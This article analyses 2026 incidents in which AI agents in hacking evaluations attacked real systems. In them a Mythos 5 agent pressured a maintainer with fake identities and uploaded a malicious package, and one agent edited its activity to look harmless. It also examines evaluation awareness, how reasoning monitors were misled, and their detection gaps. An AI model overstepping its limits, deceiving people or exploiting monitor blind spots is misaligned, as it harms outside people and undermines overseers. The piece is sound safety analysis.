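AISI's incident was smaller, and its staff reacted faster. The *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

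An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 was found to have tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, up to three days before the alarm. The alarm led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If the alarm concerned only that first run, AISI's monitoring had caught one of the ten runs that went wrong, the one with the most sustained and serious activity.

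AISI has also scanned around 40,000 older evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In its first account, the institute said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings, or when the agent had understood it was dealing with real people.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in the year's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. His explanation fits the incident at AISI, which had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran, but it fits OpenAI's less well, because people there had seen several warnings and misjudged them.

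### Do newer models behave better, or recognise the test?

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the UK incident on October 23. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

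Awareness of being tested could explain the drop in attacks without any change in how the models treat real people. Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of the runs where it says it is being tested and in 50 percent of the runs where it doesn't. If the share of runs where it says this rises from 20 to 80 percent, its overall attack rate falls from 42 to 18 percent, even though it is as dangerous as before when it thinks the situation is real.

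Awareness of testing can also make attacks more likely, because a model may attack if it concludes that everything is simulated and nobody will get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. If the two attack rates in the example were reversed, the same rise in awareness would raise the overall rate from 18 to 42 percent. If newer models are like this, a fall in attacks despite more talk of testing would understate their improvement.

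Researchers can't settle the matter just by sorting runs by what the model says. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared to suspect a test in about 29 percent of transcripts without writing it down, based on tools for studying the model's internals. Varying the evidence that the target is real is more informative. If a newer model's attack rate stays low as that evidence gets stronger, better training becomes the more likely explanation.

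Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, particularly because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour from a model that says it is being tested deserves less weight.

### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

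Anthropic announced on July 30 that it had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of past security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its earlier search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and, by Anthropic's assessment, no others as severe. This is reassuring about conspicuous incidents, but the search depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude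 models.

Anthropic also revised its view of the earlier cases. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of that run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

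Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misconduct this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI's figures suggest that this gap in testing matters. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there, so a developer that tested its agents only on solvable tasks would have seen very little of this behaviour.

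Some behaviour may appear only during longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic began using the model internally under monitoring.

### When training changes what the model writes

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what it does, and training can change what it writes. Suppose training penalises shortcuts only when the written reasoning mentions them. Before training, the model took 1,000 shortcuts and mentioned 900. Afterwards it mentions 360. It may now take far fewer shortcuts, or it may still take all 1,000 and leave 640 unmentioned. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would show a 60 percent fall in both cases, so the developer would need another way to detect shortcuts, such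 as checking the finished work.

Not mentioning the shortcut avoids the penalty just as well as not taking it, so the model need not intend to hide anything. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues think this may help explain why its agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning.

### How good are the monitors, on the published figures?

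OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested current monitors on the 2026 incidents. A detection rate from such a test means little without the false-positive rate (the share of innocent activity the monitor flags), because a monitor that flagged everything would have caught every incident.

| Monitor | Test cases | Result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor of agents' reasoning | The Hugging Face incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | None given |
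| OpenAI's automatic reviewer for coding agents | Some runs from the same incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run | None given |
| Anthropic's new live blocking monitors | Anthropic's own incidents | Caught the behaviour "reliably" | None given |
| Claude Fable 5's filters against cyber misuse | Anthropic's three main incidents | Would have blocked 3 of 3 | None given |
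| Anthropic's filter for autonomous coding | The same three incidents | Would have blocked 2 of 3 | None given |
| Anthropic's new monitors of models' reasoning | Anthropic's own incidents | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others | None given |

These results are encouraging but come from very few cases. Detecting two out of three incidents is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, and even that range assumes the incidents were a random sample of all such behaviour, which they were not. The companies also knew about the incidents when they tested the monitors, and had built or expanded some of the monitors in response, so the tests show that they would probably catch the same thing again.

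The misuse filters' perfect score is even less informative about misbehaving agents. These filters look for hacking, which the agents were assigned to do, so they would probably also have blocked an agent that stayed within the exercise. That is why evaluators switch them off.

Anthropic's reasoning-based monitors missed the incident that worried the company most, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. After studying the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues later warned that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. There is no good evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to fool the monitors, but a model that was trying might fool them more often.

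The investigation at OpenAI allows a rough estimate of a false-positive rate. One search of about 1,300 transcripts looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the misconduct. It returned 10 results, of which the investigators judged 3 to 6 to be real, a precision of 30 to 60 percent. If each result came from a different transcript, the false-positive rate was 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Even at 0.3 percent, a monitor reading the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second pass would wrongly flag about 28,000. Nobody knows how many real cases the search missed, and the agents had no reason to hide this behaviour from it.

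None of the AI systems in these test cases behaved like a capable evader. OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and overloaded a shared service, and Anthropic says its models never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. The agent in the UK test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but only after people outside AISI had challenged it in public.

Planted tests come closer to measuring what monitors miss. In SHADE-Arena, researchers instruct a model to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one while a monitor watches. Failure First, a site that analyses AI safety documents, lists "stealth" rates from Anthropic's published results of 4 to 5 percent for Mythos Preview and 0 to 3 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6, but gives no false-positive rate. If the stealth rate is the share of runs in which the model finished the hidden task unnoticed,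 the model may have failed at the task or refused it in many of the other runs, so we can't assume the monitor caught them all. The detection rate would be the share of runs with a completed hidden task that the monitor flagged.
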